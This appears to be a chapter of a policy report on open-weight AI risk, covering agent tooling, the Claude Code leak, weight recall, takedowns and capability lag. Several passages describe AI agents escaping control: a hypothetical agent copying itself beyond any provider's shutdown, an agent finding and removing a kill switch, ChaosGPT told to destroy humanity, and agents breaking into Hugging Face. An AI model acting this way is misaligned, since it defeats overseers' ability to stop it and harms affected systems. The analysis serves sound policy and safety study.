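The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, so an open model had helped a company recover from an attack by closed ones. A provider could have solved the same problem by giving Hugging Face's security staff a less restricted version, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some vetted defenders. But a company under attack can't wait long for approval, and a small organisation may never get it. Hosted access would also have required sending the passwords to the provider.

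Defenders have some lasting advantages in cybersecurity. They can examine their source code before they publish it, and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A single fix can protect everyone who installs it. But attackers can choose the weakest target and need only one way in. A large software company with a good security team may gain more from an open model than its attackers do. A small water utility that runs old software and has no security staff probably won't, and it will face more capable attackers.

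The effect of openness therefore depends on how quickly the slower defenders can improve. Evidence from Project Glasswing suggests that many of them need people to check and fix flaws more than they need a model to find them. Open weights don't supply those people, although a model that can also write and test reliable patches would reduce the shortage.

### Whether openness helps defenders in biology

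Amodei's objection that attackers may gain more than defenders is strongest here. In his reply for Anthropic, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of how long a response takes even in the best case.

The history of those vaccines largely supports him. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. US regulators authorised it in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. AI might speed up vaccine design, but testing, producing and distributing the vaccine took most of the time. Governments can shorten those stages by preparing factories and trial plans in advance, but they can't deliver immunity overnight, as a software company can deliver a patch.

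Openness also seems to contribute less to biological defence than to software defence. Publishing a model doesn't provide sensors, masks, factories or clinical trials. The laboratories that need expert AI help with dangerous viruses are few enough for a provider to vet, so they could use a hosted model. Software defenders include millions of organisations and volunteers, too many for any provider to vet.

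An attacker also faces physical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and learning laboratory skills. Supporters of open release can reasonably argue that good DNA screening would prevent more attacks than withholding a model. But this argument works only if screening covers nearly all suppliers before the models are available, and the test with the 1918 influenza virus suggests that coverage was far below that level. Until nearly all suppliers screen, a person could consistently support publishing models that are good at finding software flaws and oppose publishing those that give expert help with making viruses.

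The tests that Amodei wants before release can't fully show whether attackers or defenders gain more. They can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could detect an outbreak or how many suppliers would notice a suspicious order. Governments would have to test those defences separately, for instance with more disguised orders and practice outbreaks.

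## Whether agent tooling can be withheld

The hacker in the OALABS case could give very vague instructions because agent tooling carried out each action the model suggested and then prompted it for the next one. If developers kept such tooling private, people with a capable model might find it harder to use the model this way. How much harder depends on how difficult the tooling is to write, and on how much better the best versions are than a simple one.

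### The loop

The cycle behind Amazon's email demonstration needs only a few lines of code. In simplified Python, it looks like this:

```
history = [goal]
while True:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    if reply.done:
        break
    result = run(reply.command)
    history += [reply, result]
```

Here `ask_model` sends the model the text so far and a description of the actions it can take, and `run` passes a command to the computer. To sort a folder of photos by month, the model might first output a command to list the files. The program runs that command, adds the file names to the history and sends the updated history back. The model might then output a command to read the date stored in each photo. This continues until the model outputs a message that the job is done.

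Both functions need a little more code, but the model and the operating system do the hard parts. A sensible version would also stop after a set number of steps and ask the user before deleting anything. A programming student could write all this in an afternoon, and a current model can write it on request.

### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered prompts. Within weeks, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI. Both programs used GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks, prioritize them and carry them out, and stored notes outside the model. Nakajima had GPT-4 write BabyAGI's code. Auto-GPT quickly rose to the top of the rankings on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Somebody soon set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, but it made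 no real progress.

Auto-GPT also did poorly at more ordinary tasks. It wandered off topic, left jobs half finished and got stuck repeating itself. Some people found it useful for market research, but GPT-4 could do most of that on its own.

One writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that people would clearly turn models into agents whatever anyone advised, so it was better for them to start while the models were weak. Society would then meet more capable agents gradually and have a chance to learn from early accidents. The writer contrasted this with an "agent overhang", in which people held back for years and then suddenly added tooling to a very powerful model. A reader objected that the reasoning was circular, because the main evidence that people wouldn't hold back was Auto-GPT itself, and hardly anyone had asked them to. That is a fair criticism of how people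 in AI safety responded in 2023, but even if many of them had campaigned against agents, a single hobbyist could still have written the loop.

ChaosGPT led one reader, who had worried about AI systems deceiving their makers, to think the important question was whether anyone on Earth could use a system to cause a catastrophe if they seriously tried. Others found ChaosGPT reassuring because it planned so badly. One writer predicted in a post that the internet would be full of such agents within a year, but a reader who returned to the post later saw no obvious sign of them. The tooling was already free, so the more likely obstacle was that the models were not yet good enough to use it.

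### What mature tooling adds

Modern tooling is much more elaborate than the basic loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has more than 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, according to *Inside Claude Code*. It can start subagents, other agents that each take on part of a job. It keeps an index of its notes and loads the full notes only when it needs them. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, Claude Code replaces older parts with summaries.

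*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such features contribute. It started with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives a model little more than a command line, and added features to it. It tested the results with two Chinese models on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate a program from scratch after observing how the original behaves. With mini-SWE-agent alone, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. The table gives the change in points from each addition and from switching to a full-featured harness.

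| Change to the tooling | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Add subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Add compression of the agent's history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Add all the features tested | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| Switch to OpenCode, an open-source harness | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Switch to Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

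Compression lowered the scores, probably because it discarded details that the agent needed later. Even so, adding all the features together gave about four-fifths of the improvement from switching to Claude Code. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, but it was also the best harness for these two. OpenCode, which anyone can download, scored less than one point lower, so a user who could not get Claude Code would have lost very little on this test.

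Tests on other kinds of programming give similar results. *SWE-Serve* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with Codex and Claude Code, the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75.5% of the 53 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% with Codex. Claude Opus 5 solved 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% with Claude Code. With so few tasks, the small differences may be due to chance, but the companies' own tooling gave no visible advantage.

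*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models with three harnesses and attributed 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness and 2.7% to the model. Differences between the tasks accounted for much more. The harness mainly affected running costs. Kimi K3, for example, processed twice as much text per solved task with mini-SWE-agent as with the Pi harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed a larger and more varied set of coding agents. Where it could compare the same models across several harnesses, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14%, and how well the two suited each other for the remaining 5%.

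Tooling seems to have mattered more for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a coding test ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. Hu and colleagues found the same trend in bug repair but not in more open-ended work, where only the stronger models made good use of a complex harness. So better tooling can become more valuable as models improve, if the task is complicated enough.

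### Where tooling makes a large difference

*SpatialBench* (2025) tested agents on analyzing spatial biology data, which record where in a tissue particular genes are active. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 38.4% of the questions correctly with a basic harness, 48.1% with Claude Code, and 61.7% with a harness from Latch suited to this kind of work. Most of the improvement came on tasks with many steps.

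A badly matched harness can also reduce a model's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison between SWE-agent, a harness designed for software engineering, and a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the harness barely affected how models ranked on one test but could reorder them on another.

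These tests measure useful work, and their results may not hold for attacks. Anthropic's V8 test provides a little evidence on hacking. With a private harness, one model completed attacks that it had failed to complete with the standard one. Mythos Preview, using the standard harness, succeeded far more often than that model, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

Keeping general-purpose tooling private would therefore do little to hinder someone with a strong model. Withholding specialised tooling could have more effect, particularly in fields that still lack good public alternatives.

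### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which became a test of whether a company can recall tooling. People could already download the program, but only in a scrambled form that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that led to the readable original. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report, puts the exposed material at about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. No model weights leaked. Copies of the code appeared on GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*.

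Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent GitHub a copyright complaint. GitHub then disabled about 8,100 code repositories. It disabled the entire network of linked copies because Anthropic had said most of them infringed its copyright in the same way (PiunikaWeb, 2026), although heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes more than 8,100 separate requests. A year earlier, GitHub had also applied one complaint from Anthropic to a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

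The 2026 takedown also affected developers who had only copied material that Anthropic had made public. Anthropic said this was unintentional and cut the complaint back to one repository and 96 copies, according to *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a PCMag article reposted by APH Networks. It's unclear how many of the original 8,100 repositories contained leaked code, so 8,100 is a poor measure of how far the leak had spread. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, by The Innovation Attorney, notes that copies also reached decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. PiunikaWeb reported that the leaked files had become harder to find, which may have put off casual users.

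A rewrite made removing exact copies less important. By his own account in *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), the developer Sigrid Jin woke at 4 a.m. to news of the leak, used an AI coding tool based on OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the main features in Python, and published the result before sunrise. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* reports that 100,000 GitHub users starred the project within a day. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they indicate interest more than use. Jin acknowledged that the first version had fewer working parts than the original. Developers have since moved it to the programming language Rust.

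Copyright was a weak basis for stopping the rewrite. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) explains that copyright protects code as written, but people are generally allowed to study how a program works and write a similar one. Protecting what a program does requires a patent. Anthropic also may not hold copyright in all the leaked code, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it and US law requires a human author.

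A law aimed at dangerous tooling could cover rewrites as well as copies. But officials would have to decide whether each new program did the same thing as a forbidden one, and AI can now produce new versions in hours. They could more easily identify a program built for a particular kind of attack than separate a dangerous general-purpose harness from the thousands people use for ordinary work. In the United States, free-speech protection for code might also limit such a law.

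The leak is better evidence about a policy of publishing models while keeping their tooling secret than about whether a company could recall a model. A capable model can help replace the secret tooling. Model weights are far larger than tooling, and nobody can rewrite them in a night.

### Open agents already in use

Even if Anthropic had recovered every copy, people could have used many other agents. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are free, and the tests above suggest that they are about as good as the companies' products for many programming tasks. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, became popular in early 2026. Users run it on their own computers, connect it to accounts such as email, and choose which model it uses.

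Some projects make agents practical on cheap hardware. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness for models with only two or four billion weights, which can run on a Windows PC. Such models are far weaker than the largest open-weight models, but they don't require an account with an AI company or a rented server. A government that wanted to withhold agent tooling would have to find and restrict all these projects.

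### The stop button

A copied harness still needs a model. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the documentation for the current version of Jin's rewrite, tells users to supply an API key, which identifies a customer to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic couldn't recall the harness, but it can still refuse requests from a particular customer. The documentation also explains how to connect Claw Code to a model on the user's own computer, in which case no provider can block them.

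In 2023, a LessWrong reader imagined an agent based on a hosted GPT model that broke into a supercomputer, or tricked a company's IT staff, while pursuing some other goal. It might even obtain more API keys and start copies of itself. But it would need an answer from OpenAI's machines at every step, so OpenAI could stop it by blocking its access. An agent running on an open-weight model might keep copying itself to other computers, and no single company could turn off all the copies. The reader thought a frightening but limited accident with a hosted agent might persuade governments to act before the more dangerous kind appeared.

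He was thinking about agents that escape their users' control, but the argument also applies to misuse. A provider can stop a criminal's agent mid-attack by closing the account. OpenAI closed an account that it linked to the campaign Unit 42 described, but the hacker could still use DeepSeek.

The ability to shut an agent down also helps only if somebody notices a reason to use it. The OALABS hacker ran more than 1,000 sessions on hosted models and had several stolen Claude installations, so closing one account might not have ended his attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI controlled the machines that ran them. A provider that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning can't prevent an attack that takes minutes, though it can prevent the next one.

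An open-weight agent can sometimes be shut down. If it runs a very large model on rented servers, the cloud company can switch them off. The company would first have to learn what the customer was doing, and it can see less than the provider of a hosted model can. If the agent runs a small model on a home computer, the police may have to find the computer to stop it.

Developers could also build a kill switch into the tooling. One LessWrong reader wrote one for Auto-GPT and offered it to the project. A kill switch helps an honest user whose agent starts deleting the wrong files, but someone who wants to cause harm can remove it or write an agent loop without one. Another reader warned that a more capable agent might find the switch and remove it too.

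### Limits on tooling when the provider controls the model

Restrictions on tooling are more practical for a closed model, because the provider can make them a condition of access. The provider could accept requests only from approved harnesses, limit how many steps an agent may take without human approval, or slow down accounts that run many agents at once. Businesses that run long automated jobs would object to some of these limits, so a provider might apply them only to new or unverified customers.

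Official tooling can also help a provider decide who may use a model. *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities accused Claude Code of tracking users' locations, and that Anthropic defended the practice as necessary for security. Users can get around checks on their own machines by altering the program or writing another that imitates it. The leak made this easier, and the security firm Tanium warned that criminals could study the leaked code to learn how its guardrails worked. Checks on the provider's servers are harder to avoid because every request has to pass through them.

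The provider can also run the whole agent loop on its own servers. Customers then send a goal and get back a finished result, and neither the weights nor the tooling leaves the company. This would suit specialised tooling that makes a model much better at something dangerous. For example, a company with a harness for finding flaws in power stations' software could let the stations' operators use it without giving anyone a copy. Other people could try to build their own, but only with a model whose provider could monitor them.

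Once a capable model's weights are public, banning general-purpose agent tooling would do very little to prevent misuse. The ban would mostly inconvenience people who use agents to write software or answer email, while anyone willing to break it could ask the model to write a harness. There is a better case for withholding polished attack tools, which might greatly help the novices in the Cisco Talos study, whose own tools worked poorly. Withholding them would probably delay the opportunists in Commey's model but do little to stop skilled attackers, and the delay would shrink as models became better at writing such tools.

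Tooling also complicates the tests that Amodei and others want before release. On the SpatialBench questions, Opus 4.5 would look much less capable to an evaluator with only the basic harness than to one with Latch's. An evaluator who tested for dangerous skills with only a basic harness could approve an open-weight model that becomes dangerous when somebody publishes better tooling, so these tests should use the best specialised tooling available.

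## Whether published weights can be kept from determined users

A person who wants a particular published model needs a copy of the file, unlike someone who wants an agent harness, so a government trying to stop them has to deal with the copies. Most people download the file from a hosting site, usually Hugging Face. Some then repost it under other accounts, compress or alter it, or send it directly from one computer to another.

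### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users send one another pieces of a file directly, so no central server holds it.

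An independent researcher who goes by shawwn said his BitTorrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, but among the first files to arrive he found the private link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, so he shared it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He said he then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, where people could get the model. He considered download fees one of the biggest obstacles to distributing large models, because most hosts would have charged thousands of dollars if millions of people wanted the files.

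He also thought Meta could identify the leaker by that link. Identifying the leaker might have deterred others, but it couldn't undo the leak. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to find through various torrents. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright complaint about shawwn's download script, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories.

Lack of skill held people back only briefly. Many early users thought LLaMA performed poorly because Meta's sample code ran it with bad settings. Once Shawwn worked out better settings, anyone who read them could use them.

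### Counting the copies

Meta had at least chosen LLaMA's first recipients. Far more people get the weights when a developer publishes them openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads. The paper contrasts it with GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI could return to an earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

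The Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025) listed 3,626,226 downloads in one month. For open models as a whole, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

Repeat downloads inflate Hugging Face's public download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the company's internal records, which leave out duplicates, and calls the public counts less precise. Even the internal records can't show who kept the files.

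### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose a government orders everyone to delete a model, but N people still have a copy, and each independently republishes it with probability p. The probability that no one republishes it is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Holders | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
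| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |

Nobody has measured p, so these numbers are illustrations of how reliably holders would have to comply. If only one in 1,000 of gpt-oss-120b's downloads in that month left a separate person with a lasting copy, there would be about 3,600 holders, and with p at 0.1% the chance of republication would be about 97%. With 10,000 holders, p would have to be about one in 195,000 to bring that chance down to 5%.

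Real holders don't decide independently. Suppose a harsh new law has a 50% chance of frightening all 10,000 of them into obeying, and if it fails, each independently republishes with probability 0.2%. The average probability per holder is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one republishes is only about 50%. A recall might also provoke people to republish a file they would otherwise have left on an old disk.

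The formula also gives every holder the same p, but a few enthusiasts may be almost certain to republish the weights, and one of them is enough to keep the weights available. Some such enthusiasts have already begun making copies, before any government has asked for a recall.

### Copies made in advance

Pirate Face creates BitTorrent links for models on Hugging Face and claims the links "can never be taken down". It lists more than 669,000 eligible models. Each file has a checksum, a short code that lets users confirm they have an exact copy.

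The promise depends on people continuing to share the files. One of its lists showed a single seeder (a person offering a complete copy) for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, so by that count the copy would have disappeared from the network if one person had switched off a computer. The 56-gigabyte Qwen3.8-27B had seven seeders. Few people have a reason to seed the files while Hugging Face still offers them, and a ban might well attract more seeders.

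*LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only archive that uses BitTorrent. Members earn credit for sharing, and they earn four times as much when a model has only one copy left. On 30 November 2026 the archive held 33 items, including 23 models altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face still hosted all the originals, so the members were preparing for removals that hadn't happened.

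The whole archive came to about 936 gigabytes, or an average of 28 per item. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). Even at 4 bits each, they would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the entire archive. Volunteers can easily preserve small models. A recall of the largest ones is somewhat more likely to work, because fewer people have the disk space and patience to republish them.

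### Altered versions and hosting sites

A takedown order that lists particular files will miss altered versions, because even compressing a model changes its checksum. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the trained refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Deleting an original left the copies in place. After the company collected its data, the second most active redistributor of these models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed versions it had posted, but 10a Labs says other copies persist elsewhere.

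The same data suggest that a hosting site could have more effect by acting against a few accounts, since three had posted 52% of the compressed copies. Software developers also tended to use whatever was easiest to install. New applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the supply of altered models surged, and it coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that can fetch and run a model with one command. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The counts are approximate, because a language model sorted the results and no person checked its work. If they are roughly right, removing a model from the most convenient sources would put off many casual users even if copies survived elsewhere.

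Hugging Face has barely tried to keep harmful models off its site. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that similar models were still on the site, including others by the same maker. The company didn't explain why it had removed one and left the others. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this was very different from offering everybody models with the safeguards already removed.

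Governments could put pressure on Hugging Face, as MacCarthy proposes. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). One American company would then own the main hosting site, which has more than 3 million models, and also sell many of the chips that run them. That would make Nvidia a very accessible chokepoint for US officials. But Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised to keep the site open to every model builder and co-wrote the industry letter in favour of open weights, so Nvidia probably won't restrict open models voluntarily.

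### Hardware

A person with the file still needs a machine that can run it. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, while Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the memory for the weights alone, and a working model needs more.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
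| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | One H100 |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen H100s |

Hardware requirements don't stop people from running small models. Models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, which run on laptops, made up 41% of the entries 10a Labs collected. Pirate Face also lists a version of Qwen3.8-27B compressed to 12 gigabytes, which would fit on a good gaming graphics card.

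Most people who want to run a trillion-weight model have to rent the chips. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open models is therefore mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, but "well-resourced" may be too strong. In 2023 shawwn put the price of renting an A100, an older Nvidia chip, at around $2 an hour. At that price, eight of the 80-gigabyte version could hold a trillion-weight model and would cost about $16 an hour. A gang of fraudsters can afford that, and so can a lone attacker who needs the model for a weekend.

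Renting does create a record, however, because the customer has to open an account and pay. The cloud company can check who customers are and cut them off, but it has a harder time telling what they are running. Checksums catch only exact copies, and Casper and colleagues list tracing altered models among the unsolved technical problems. Identity checks on people who rent many powerful chips would be more practical than searching for forbidden files, though a criminal could use somebody else's account or a cloud company in another country.

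Many users pay a company that already runs the model instead of renting chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once it published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), other companies could host the model too. These companies can monitor requests and ban customers just as the provider of a closed model can, and a law could require them to, which would leave only the people who run the weights themselves unmonitored.

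Size is only a temporary obstacle, because the number of weights needed for a given ability falls over time. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights and outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion and was less than three years older. In March 2023 shawwn predicted that people would have something like ChatGPT on their laptops within two years, which was about right.

A 500-gigabyte, trillion-weight model with a dangerous skill would have to halve in size about five times to fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. If developers can halve the size needed for that skill every year, the skill would reach home computers in about five years. If they can do it every six months, it would take about two and a half. Both rates are assumptions, and the size needed may fall more slowly for a skill that relies on memorised facts, as some laboratory work does, than for one that relies on reasoning. An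 attacker also doesn't have to wait, because ordinary computer memory is much cheaper than graphics memory and can hold a very large model, though the model then answers slowly.

### What takedowns of other files achieve

MacCarthy gives no data for his comparison with pirated works and child abuse images, but researchers have studied the effects of enforcement against both.

In 2012 British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a well-known piracy site. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that this hardly reduced piracy, because people moved to other sites or got around the block. When the courts ordered blocks on 19 major sites in 2013, piracy did fall, and the people affected increased their use of paid streaming services by about 12%. German police closed kino.to, a popular site for pirated films, in 2011. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert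 found that piracy dropped only briefly before other sites took its place.

Removing a model from Hugging Face alone would probably have as little effect as blocking only The Pirate Bay did. For a larger effect, a government would have to act against most of the convenient sources at about the same time. Removal would also work better if users had a legal substitute, as film viewers did. People who want an AI model for ordinary work would have many substitutes, but someone who wants a model that will help with a crime would not.

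Google and Microsoft began blocking searches for child abuse images in 2013. Two years later, the researcher Chad Steel reported that such searches had fallen by 67% in a year. Some searchers may have moved to places he couldn't measure. Playpen, a hidden site for these images, had more than 150,000 users when the FBI took it over in 2015. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, says the UK's share of known material fell from 18% in 1996 to less than 1% now. Servers in other countries still host a great deal of it.

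Enforcement against model weights would probably achieve less than enforcement against child abuse images. Nearly every country bans those images, and no respectable company wants to host them, whereas a popular open model would stay legal in many countries and thousands of businesses would want to keep using it. Websites can also recognise known images automatically, even after small changes, but they have no equally reliable test for an altered model. The largest models are harder to share, though, since people can send a photograph in a text message but not 1,400 gigabytes.

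### Which misuses this would reduce

Reducing casual access would be worthwhile for harms that many people commit with little effort. Sexual images are the clearest case. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. These models can run on home computers, so hardware limits wouldn't help. Removing them from the sites where people find them could prevent many of the images, although committed offenders would keep their copies.

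The same is true of harassment, petty fraud, and hacking by novices who depend on ready-made tools. The benefit would be smaller, because these people could switch to an older open model or get past a closed model's safeguards. An organised gang or an intelligence service would hardly be affected, because it could store the weights before a ban took effect and buy or rent the chips through another company.

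Reducing the number of attempts to engineer a pandemic does little good unless most attempts would fail. Even then, takedowns by hosting sites and identity checks at cloud companies could reduce that number considerably only if attackers needed a very large model. Once a model that fits on a home computer can give enough help, neither measure can stop a person who already has the file.

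## How long a withheld capability stays out of reach

Takedowns do little to stop determined users, so the main benefit of withholding a dangerous model is the delay before anyone else publishes an equivalent, known as the capability lag. In most measurements from 2026, this lag is between two and eight months. If every capable developer held back, the capability would stay out of reach until training became cheap enough for a small group to build the model itself, which would probably take several years.

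### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as an open-weight model on some test, then counting the time between the two releases. Raschka did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. After each release, the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no open-weight model had overtaken it.

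Three other organisations publish estimates. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of its findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of hacking ability in July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | What it tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
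|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | The leading ones, on average | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The leading ones since January, on average | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
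| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The lag also varies by skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model six months older, but similar at hacking to one four months older.

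All these figures count from the day a closed model was released, when its developer may already have been using it for months. They also don't show how much better the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

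Forecasts of the lag between closed and open models have been poor when based on a single benchmark. Doubleword's partly joking *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through past results on one benchmark and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months, and on the predicted date Raschka put the lag at 93 days.

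### Hacking ability

In its July study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Someone like a data analyst could do eighteen of the tasks, while eight usually require at least ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

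The institute also had the models attack the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the institute's internal tests through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

The open-weight models were cheaper to use. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. At 28 cents a task, an attacker can afford many failed attempts. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and anyone running a downloaded copy would pay for hardware instead.

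The study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because the institute did not try to get the best possible results from them. The institute trusts the network results less than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks, and they have no defenders. It also can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The open-weight models had caught up with closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the study could not show how soon open-weight models would match those two.

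Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). US officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The British and American testing centres found a much larger gap in hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts.

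In tests on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public could not have got the same results from them. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2, but reported that Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on the harder set of challenges.

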